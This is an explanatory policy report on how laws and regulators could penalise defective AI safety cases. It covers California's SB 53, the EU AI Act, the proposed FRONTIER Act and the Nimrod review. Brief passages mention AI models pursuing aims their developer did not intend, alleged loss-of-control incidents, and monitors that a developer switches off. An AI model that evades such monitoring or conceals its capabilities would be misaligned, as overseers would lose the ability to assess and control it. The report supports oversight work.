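# Penalties for defective safety cases submitted by AI developers

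## What a safety case is and what AI developers must now submit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company that builds or operates the system writes the case, and a board or regulator relies on it to decide whether the system may go ahead. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, and engineers in petrochemicals, railways, aerospace, defence and self-driving cars later adopted the method. Since 2024, researchers, government institutes and several AI companies have proposed safety cases for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

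A safety case may be defective because its author skipped a test, misread a result, drew a bad conclusion from a sound result, or lied. A nuclear regulator that finds the defect can withhold the licence. AI regulators mostly have no licence to withhold, so they rely on penalties, which require the developer to have broken a legal duty. Which defects can be punished therefore depends largely on what the law requires developers to write down, publish or file.

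### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer that wants to release a new model might claim that the model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. To be worth checking, the claim has to name a standard for acceptable risk and the setting in which the model will be used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate components and sketches both for an imaginary model. Under its standard, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. In its setting, anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's interface, while a second AI system monitors for misuse and flags it to staff. The sketch also allows a margin for a year of improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training.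 Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The argument connects the claim to the test results. In the biological example, it is what safety researchers call an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In outline, the argument has four steps: experts have identified the abilities a model would need to make a real difference to an attacker; the model lacks those abilities; the testers worked hard enough that they would have found them if the model had them; and nothing users are likely to do to the model within the margin will supply them. Any of these steps can fail, but a failure of testing is the hardest to notice because a badly run test produces the same low score as an incapable model.

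The evidence is whatever supports each step. Buhl and colleagues list a report on how the developer identified the risks, the names and conclusions of the experts it consulted, the evaluation results with the script that produced them, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave) and a forecast of later improvement. None of this directly measures a one-in-ten-million chance. Readers have to use judgement to get from test scores to that number, and disputes over AI safety cases are likely to be about that judgement.

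Of the three parts, the argument is the easiest to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for using evidence alone to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. More broadly, they object that AI developers tend to base safety cases on testers having found nothing wrong by the time of release. An aircraft-engine maker argues from design decisions taken throughout development, and its tests, including bird strikes, are one step among many. Without that history, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms a decision the company has already made. Some dependence on late testing looks unavoidable for AI, because nobody can yet explain a trained neural network the way engineers can explain an engine. Even so, this does not excuse developers from recording what they chose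 to do during training.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which differ from safety cases. A framework is a company-wide policy on which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, while a safety case concerns one model. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it avoids unacceptable risk. American law so far requires the framework but not most of that explanation.

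### Who writes it and who reviews it

The developer's staff write the safety case, and colleagues who did not write it carry out an internal review. An outside reviewer, such as an auditor, may then examine it before it goes to the decision-makers. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how OpenAI would review training runs internally under guidelines it issued in September 2026. Several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would read each safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This holds the right people accountable, but some of the executives with a veto want the run to go ahead, so the check depends on the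 reviewers with no stake in the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places two more bodies above this process. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible. They will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, and public reports will follow. OpenAI announced the agreement in the same week that California sued it over a series of incidents in which the state alleges a loss of control. The company tied the arrangement to a voluntary accord it had signed with the White House, so the access is voluntary rather than required by statute.

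### Acceptance regimes and disclosure regimes

Under an acceptance regime, an activity may not start or continue until a regulator has accepted the safety case. Buhl and colleagues give nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and railways as examples. The company must show that its system is safe, because a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. If the case doesn't persuade the regulator, it fails, even if its author was honest.

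Under a disclosure regime, developers must produce truthful documents but don't need approval. The burden moves to the enforcer, who has to prove that the company failed to produce a document, made a false statement or ignored a commitment it had published. An honest document with a weak argument may break no rule. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that a regulator with no power to penalise anyone could collect safety cases to learn how to review them, or that a regulator could use a safety case after a release to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

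Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with laws that listed required precautions. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues think this objection applies strongly to frontier AI. Experts have little confidence about which precautions would suffice, and rules are slow to change. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and the few companies at the frontier can afford the work. A law that prescribed specific tests would also give developers no reason to run others. Buhl and colleagues are more guarded about whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost, saying only that this is possible.

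They concede a serious weakness in safety cases. Reviewing one takes judgement, so "inadequate safety cases might sometimes pass review". Different reviewers may treat similar cases differently, and a regulator that relies on industry for its knowledge may come to favour it. Outsiders will struggle to check for these problems when the documents are long, technical and partly secret. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do. Fixed rules also have failings, especially loopholes, so the weakness does not settle the choice between rules and safety cases. Two competent reviewers can disagree about the same argument, and a developer whose weak case passed can point to the approval. A penalty therefore needs a test of fault as well as a reviewer's low opinion of the case.

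### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must cover how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the act defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also cover what precautions they take, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and how they use outside evaluators.

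With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of the risk from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, subject to a good-faith defence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. As in California, large developers will have to publish a framework, provide a report with each new model and give notice of safety incidents, which New York requires within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, which describes a proposed federal law, groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related statutes. The federal bill would displace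 state duties on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which the three state laws together cover.

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest model-level duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this class. Providers must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign its safety chapter write a framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report, which they send to the Commission's AI Office.

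That model report comes closer to a safety case than anything American law requires. It must contain the developer's detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, a description of the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These amount to a claim, an argument and a scope, though the report doesn't use those names. The developer must send the report to the AI Office but doesn't need the office to accept it before releasing the model.

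None of these laws requires a safety case by name or makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept one before release. Current penalties therefore apply to defects in parts of a safety case. A false account of test results is a defect in the evidence. A framework with no thresholds for dangerous capability has a gap in its argument, and a company that ignores its framework has made a false claim about its own conduct. A report that is honest and complete but badly reasoned is harder to penalize. In California, an enforcer would struggle to identify a duty that such a report breaches, whereas under the European code the developer has promised to supply the reasoning as well.

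In early 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. The model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The group argued that the framework then called for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do, but it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The two sides were arguing over how to read a company policy rather than whether the model was safe. A safety case would have required OpenAI to explain why the model was safe enough without the extra safeguards, and a reviewer could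 have tested that explanation whichever reading was right.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to show how its practices line up with both SB 53 and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to frontier models as California defines them and to general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU act. A defect in a shared text, such as an ambiguity, could give enforcers in California and the EU a case each, under different rules.

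### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had not enacted a frontier-safety law by early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and discussion drafts, some bipartisan, but no consensus on their core ideas or on whether federal law should override state law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

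The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed of the proposals here. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and undergo a yearly audit. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, that organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

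This is an outcome-based standard, the kind that a safety case exists to meet. But according to a summary from its sponsor's office, the bill leaves the judgement to the verifier and does not require the developer to set out the argument itself. If the verifier got it wrong, investigators might find a framework, test results and an opinion, but no explanation from the developer of how they fit together. Developers would not need prior approval to release a model, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

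By late September, Senate talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. The draft they were discussing was based on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to come after the November election. A duty of care would cover carelessness that a disclosure law misses, since a court could consider whether the developer acted reasonably as well as whether it told the truth.

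Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. A November note from the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Covered developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and only on narrow grounds. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws, so a federal law modeled on either bill could replace the duties that state penalties now enforce.

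### What developers say they would accept

OpenAI has moved furthest in public towards compulsory safety cases, though its proposal is narrower than it first appears. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wanted to limit them to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and noted that OpenAI had supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

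OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* nearly three weeks later. The company wrote that "structured safety documentation" should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treated that as a goal (an "aspirational north star"), not a requirement. It explained that each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers did not foresee, which makes it hard to construct an argument as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

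The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. This resembles an acceptance regime, except that the company accepts its own cases. Other developers have voluntarily moved in the same direction. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's draft bill calls for plans, tests and reports, according to Baker Botts' summary.

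On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared standards on how capable AI should become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures. OpenAI's own figures come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that adopted the measure today would have to rely on the developer's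 unverified figures to determine when the duty to show safeguards begins.

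## Deciding whether a submission is defective and who is at fault

An enforcer needs to establish what is wrong with a safety document before asking who is at fault, because a document can be wrong without anyone being to blame, and a developer can behave badly while filing one in which every sentence is true. The enforcer can usually identify the defect from test logs and model versions, and can learn what people knew when they signed from drafts, messages and meeting notes.

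The same applies to any assurance submission, meaning any document that a developer must publish or give a regulator about the safety of its models, whether or not it is a full safety case.

### Five ways a submission can be defective

In an invented example, a developer reports that its new model cannot give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer's testers asked the model 300 technical questions, once each, in the wording an ordinary user might choose. The model declined 240 and answered 60, 15 of them correctly. The scoring script counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so the report gives a score of 5%, well below the 20% at which the developer's framework requires extra safeguards.

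The model was right on a quarter of the questions it answered. That isn't a reliable measure of its ability either, since it may have answered only the easy ones. The testers mostly measured the model's unwillingness to help, which a determined user might overcome by rephrasing the request or retraining the model to stop refusing. They barely attempted elicitation, which is evaluators' term for drawing out what a model can do.

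The report's main defect is that its evidence does not support its argument. Even if every result in it were true, its conclusion could plainly still be false. A reviewer can find this kind of defect by reading closely, without showing that anyone lied.

A false statement is easier to prove, provided the reviewer can see the underlying records. If a developer reports that testers tried each question ten times and the logs record only one attempt, the report is false. Precise language makes this comparison easier. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes an investor lawsuit over the driverless-car company Cruise, whose executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan allowed the investors to pursue their claim over "Level 4", which has a published engineering definition, but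 not over "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. An AI developer also makes a testable claim when it reports that a model is below a capability threshold defined in its own framework.

A material omission leaves out something that could have changed the reviewer's decision. It is harder to spot because the reviewer doesn't know what is missing. Clues include gaps in the numbering of test runs, experts whose conclusions never appear, and differences between what the company told one audience and another. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not disclose that the car had then dragged her about 20 feet. According to Pao and colleagues, the court in an investor lawsuit compared Cruise's public account with the regulatory record and found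 the gaps sufficient for the investors to allege that the account was false and that Cruise knew it. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide what Cruise's executives had intended.

A submission can also become outdated. The developer may have tested the model properly in March and then given it a tool for planning laboratory work in June, while the report still describes the March model. To detect this, a reviewer has to compare the version tested with the version in use and check what changed. Feakins and colleagues treat a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. They cite an older complaint about "safety case shelf-ware", cases that companies finish and put away. A developer that writes its case only for release day will probably produce shelf-ware.

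The last defect is a mismatch between the safety case and what the company does. A safety case may argue soundly that the model is safe because a second AI system monitors conversations for misuse, yet the company may have switched off the monitor for two weeks to save computing power. A reviewer couldn't detect this from the text and would need operating logs, staff interviews or an audit. The company's commitment would also have to be clear enough to check, and the lack of such clarity was the difficulty when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework.

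### From honest error to knowing deception

Fault levels describe how blameworthy a developer is for a defect. An honest error is one that a careful developer could have made. Negligence means the developer took less care than a competent one would have. Recklessness means someone recognised a serious risk that the claim was wrong and filed it anyway. Knowing deception means someone knew the submission would mislead. These levels are hard to tell apart in practice, particularly where nobody has agreed what competent testing involves.

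In the biological-weapon example, a developer could submit the same 5% score for very different reasons. The testers may have used a common scoring script, described it in the report and not realised that counting refusals as failures would hide the model's ability. This is an honest error if other competent laboratories were making the same mistake, but it starts to look negligent if published guidance had already warned against it.

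Suppose the framework gives internal reviewers two weeks, but a manager gave them one afternoon. The reviewers and the manager were sincere, but anyone with time to open the results file would have seen the 240 refusals. The company was negligent in how it organised the review. Blaming the individual reviewers would be harsh unless they could have refused to sign.

An overruled objection is more serious. Suppose an evaluator writes to the head of the project that the model's refusals may be hiding real ability, and asks for another week to test a version trained not to refuse. The project head declines because of the launch date, and the report doesn't mention the exchange. That is probably reckless, because the project head had a specific warning and a way to check it. But staff often disagree about evaluations, and the person who objects is sometimes wrong. If the project head answered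 with technical reasons and recorded them, the decision could have been reasonable even if the evaluator was later proved right.

In the fourth version, the developer runs the extra test, and the retrained model scores 31%, above the warning level. The developer leaves the result out of the safety case. This is knowing deception if those responsible understood what the result meant. They may say that they discarded the run because the test questions had leaked into the training data. An enforcer should then check whether they recorded this reason at the time and whether they also discarded favourable runs with the same problem.

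In the fifth version, someone changes 31% to 13%. Once investigators establish that the change was deliberate, an innocent explanation is unlikely, but it is still uncertain who knew. An employee may have deceived both the company and the regulator, in which case the company is at fault for whatever allowed one person to alter a result unnoticed.

In the sixth version, the developer tests properly and reports truthfully, but the June update makes the report out of date. The developer made an honest error if it ran sensible checks on the update and missed the change. It was negligent if it ran no checks, and knowingly deceptive if it found the new ability and left the old report in place. The date of the original report doesn't settle whether the developer is at fault, because any blameworthy conduct came later.

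### What each law counts as a violation

Legislatures have not adopted this scale directly. They use words such as "misleading", "knowingly" and "complete", which divide the six versions in different places.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Does it reach omissions? | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | No "materially false or misleading statement" | If the omission makes a statement misleading | None stated, but the law excuses statements both honest and reasonable |
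| EU AI Act, Article 101 | No "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" | Yes | Intention or negligence |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | No "inaccurate statement" or "false impression" in a transparency report | If the omission creates a false impression | Knowledge |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(p) | No "material misrepresentation or omission" in a post-assessment report | Yes | None stated |
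| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9 | Information "complete and accurate in all material respects" | Yes | None stated |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts a statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so honesty isn't enough. A developer that sincerely believed its 5% score, but tested so poorly that no competent laboratory would have relied on it, loses the defence. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. Still, a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill on its way through the legislature.

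The exception covers only the ban on false and misleading statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document or to follow its own framework, and neither of those provisions has an exception for good faith. The hurried review would therefore be a violation if the framework had promised reviewers two weeks. Omitting the 31% may also be a violation, since a large developer must summarise the results of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework. The developer could reply that the extra test was an experiment outside the framework, so the case could depend on how a company labels its tests. Smaller frontier developers are also subject to the ban on false statements, but the act's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

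New York's original RAISE Act, as the National Law Review summarised it, barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions. The amended text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's ban and exception almost word for word. It drops "knowingly", so enforcers no longer have to prove knowledge, but it also drops the express ban on omissions. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A vague framework should therefore be easier to challenge in New York.

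Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models if they intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The word "incomplete" makes omissions much simpler to deal with, and the requirement of intent or negligence protects developers from fines for mistakes that nobody could reasonably have avoided.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for reactor operators and licence applicants, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, does not mention fault in its accuracy requirement, so an honest error breaches it if the error is material. This suits a licensing system, where the regulator relies on the applicant's figures to decide whether a plant may run. The rule would be harder to apply to AI, because engineers can usually say what a complete set of reactor data contains, but nobody can list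 every test that might reveal a dangerous ability in a model.

Section 4(e) of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression about the subjects that a transparency report must cover, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception looks redundant, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate will rarely be acting in good faith. It might protect a deliberate simplification, such as a vague description of a dangerous test, but otherwise the knowledge requirement already protects both honest and careless developers.

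Section 5, on the licensed verifiers that the largest developers must hire, is different. Within 30 days of receiving each assessment from its verifier, a developer must send the government a post-assessment report that summarises the findings and includes the verifier's opinion on the developer's planned corrections. Section 5(p) penalises a material misrepresentation or omission in that report and doesn't mention knowledge, whereas section 5(o) forbids the verifier to "knowingly" make the same kinds of misstatement. Courts usually presume that a legislature meant to leave out a word it used in a neighbouring provision, so a developer could probably be liable for a careless summary. A defendant would still argue that "misrepresentation" itself implies some dishonesty.

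The stricter test covers what the developer tells the government about the verifier's findings, while the weaker one covers what it tells the public about its own tests. In the invented example, the misleading 5% would appear in the transparency report, so the enforcer would have to prove knowledge. Omitted results are an exception, because section 4(d) requires the report to cover each assessment conducted under the framework and its results, and the penalty for breaching section 4 as a whole has no knowledge requirement. A developer that left out the 31% could be liable for an incomplete report even if nobody could prove that it meant to deceive.

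The American texts on AI all cover stale submissions poorly. California requires a new report when the developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The FRONTIER Act leaves the detailed criteria to regulators but defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. The laboratory-planning tool would qualify if it required a new risk assessment. Further training that raised the model's ability without changing how people use it might not qualify, unless regulators treated the result as a new model.

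The bill does better when a verifier is involved, because a verifier that determines that a developer's earlier representation is no longer accurate must report this to the government within seven days. Without such a duty, an enforcer has to argue that a developer is making the old statement again by keeping an outdated report on its website.

### Whether a candid but weak argument can lead to a fine

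Suppose the developer discloses that the testers asked each of the 300 questions once, that the model refused 240 of them, that the script scored refusals as failures, and that nobody tried to overcome the refusals. The developer still concludes that the model cannot help with a biological weapon. Any informed reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. On one reading of the present rules, the developer would not be fined under any of them.

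That reading is close to correct for the nuclear accuracy rule, under which the information may be complete and accurate even if the reasoning is poor. The regulator responds to poor reasoning by refusing the licence. The reading is mostly correct for California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the act for setting no standard for the quality of a developer's commitments and for not requiring a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has found. The group was campaigning for a stronger federal law, but the text of the act supports both criticisms.

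An enforcer in California could get around the problem in two ways. First, the conclusion is itself a statement about catastrophic risk, and it was false if the model turns out to be able to help. The state could then argue that nobody could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from those tests. The developer would answer that it misled no one, because it offered a judgement and showed its basis. That seems the better argument, though no court has decided the point. Second, the enforcer could rely on the developer's own promises. If the developer's framework commits it to testing models that have had their refusals removed, a developer that reports skipping this step admits that it broke the framework. Developers can lower this risk by promising less in their frameworks.

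The FRONTIER Act stops short of penalising weak arguments. The verifier must identify any material weakness and recommend corrections, and the developer must describe what it has done or will do about them. But section 5 doesn't list inadequate precautions among the violations it penalises, and a developer that truthfully reported that it would do nothing would appear to have met its reporting duty. Regulations could narrow this gap, since the bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and specify when corrective action is mandatory.

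The reading does not hold in the European Union. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The Commission can fine a provider that negligently breaches this duty. A provider would struggle to defend a single pass through 300 questions as state of the art, and describing it honestly would only make the breach easier to prove. But this penalty is for poor testing. If the provider tested well and reasoned badly from the results, the Commission would have to show that the provider had failed in its separate duty to assess the risk.

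### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case, that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, shows that one document can contain many levels of fault. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 service personnel on board died.

The Nimrod aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of its safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, between 2001 and 2005, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, a defence technology firm, was the independent adviser. Regulations introduced in September 2002 had made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft.

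The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to assess who was responsible for the loss of Nimrod XV230 and, more broadly, how the country compiled safety cases. He published his review on 28 October 2009 with 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He concluded that the loss was avoidable. The extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", riddled with errors, and faults it for missing the key dangers. Some of those dangers came from changes to the aircraft. British Aerospace had added hot-air ducts for cooling equipment in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, one of these ducts ruptured on another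 Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The underlying failure was assuming that the Nimrod was safe. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes the review's finding that those involved widely believed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm what they already believed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because its previous models caused no catastrophe. That inference would be even weaker, because a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

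Haddon-Cave named ten people: five from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ, as The Independent reported. Two of the military officers held four-star rank. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes his threshold for naming someone as conduct that "fell well below the standards which might reasonably have been expected", given the person's rank and role at the time. That threshold resembles negligence, but some findings went further. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the review found that Richard Oldfield, who led the work for BAE, had not been open about large gaps in the analysis. It also found that Eric Prince, a BAE manager, had been willing to let the customer receive a "deliberately misleading impression" of how complete the work was.

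These findings cover most of the fault scale. Engineers who missed a hazard after a proper search would have made an honest error. People who did not search properly because they assumed the aircraft was safe were negligent. Anyone who knew of the gaps and hid them was deceiving the customer. California's test would deny the negligent group a defence because their belief, though sincere, was unreasonable, while a law requiring knowledge would apply only to those who hid the gaps. An enforcer that assigned a single level of fault to the whole document would either let off the negligent or treat those who made honest errors too harshly.

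The review's terms of reference asked it to assign responsibility and make recommendations to the Secretary of State. It was not a trial, so the sanction it could impose itself was publicity. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report. A critical website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, argues that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of failures dating from the mid-1980s and blamed officers who served after 1998, including General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, without giving them a right of reply. The site is partisan, but its objection raises a real difficulty, because the people who sign a defective case may have inherited the problem from others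 who left years earlier.

Nimrod is an imperfect guide to AI because its hazards lay in ducts and fuel systems that a competent team could inspect. Even competent testers who are thorough can miss an ability in an AI model that a cleverer prompt would reveal. A regulator should therefore be slower to infer negligence from a missed hazard in an AI model than in an aircraft, and should look instead at how hard the developer searched.

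### Candour and the incentive to look

Many would go further and excuse honest error altogether. A developer that fears punishment for mistakes has a reason to write fewer and vaguer sentences in its safety documents, since an enforcer might later prove any of them false. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that saying nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts was probably safer than saying something that might count as misleading.

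In related legal advice, Pao and colleagues recommend that companies use plain, non-technical language in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition, and that they watch for words such as "all" and "every". This is sensible for a company facing lawsuits, but precise claims are more useful to a reviewer, and a penalty that makes developers avoid precision could leave regulators knowing less than before. Mandatory reports limit this problem because developers must still disclose their test results. However, developers might stop volunteering information that the law doesn't require, such as doubts about their own methods or failed experiments.

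One objection to excusing every sincere mistake is that it rewards developers for not testing. Suppose two companies have models with the same hidden ability. The first trains a version that does not refuse, finds that it scores 31%, and now has a bad result to disclose. The second never runs that experiment and publishes its original model's score of 5% in good faith. If fault depends on what a developer knew, only the first company could be found to have lied, so a cautious lawyer would advise the second not to run the experiment.

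A nuclear rule on licence renewals has a version of this weakness. Applicants must tell the regulator about information with significant implications for public safety, but under the text in CustomsMobile's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, they breach that duty only if they fail to report information they have "identified" as significant. An applicant that never analyses a worrying measurement, and so never identifies it as significant, does not breach the duty. In nuclear power, a separate requirement for complete and accurate information and the regulator's own technical review limit the harm, but AI enforcers have less protection of this kind.

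California's exception is the better compromise, because it requires the statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. The second company would have to explain why it relied on a test that its competitors knew was inadequate. This only works if courts can tell what a reasonable search involves, and frontier AI has few agreed standards for elicitation. Until there are more, a regulator could specify a minimum effort in advance, such as testing a version trained not to refuse, and punish developers that skip it. It could be more lenient with a developer that did the work, reported what it found and promptly corrected any conclusion that proved wrong.

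## Reviewing a submission, and what a flawed review costs

Questions of fault arise only after someone has found the defect. In the invented example, the developer reports a score of 5%. The facts that undermine that figure (the 240 refusals, the retrained version that scored 31% and the June update) are all in files the developer controls. An enforcer might learn of them through its own review, an outside reviewer, an employee or an accident. Each route needs different access and tends to miss different defects.

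### How a defect comes to light

A regulator that has only the document can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether anything the law requires is missing. These checks are enough to catch an honest but weak argument, but they won't catch a false number, because the altered score of 13% looks as plausible on paper as the true 31%. To catch a false number, the regulator needs the test logs and the scoring script, and preferably the model itself, so that its own staff can ask it the test questions again.

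Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself if the documents it has requested aren't enough to determine whether the provider complied. The Commission may also ask for access to the model, including its source code. California mostly receives documents. Its attorney general can demand the records behind them, but needs a reason to start investigating, and a well-written false report doesn't provide one. A regulator that reads a submission only at release will also miss later changes, such as the developer switching off a safeguard.

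The FRONTIER Act would give some outside reviewers much more direct access to the evidence. Under the U.S. House text, a very large developer must give its licensed verifier unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, and the verifier reports at least every six months. Document review is worst at catching outdated tests and safeguards that exist only on paper, and repeated access should make both easier to catch. Smaller developers that still count as large would hire a compliance auditor. They could forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, including the results file, so the auditor might never count the refusals in it.

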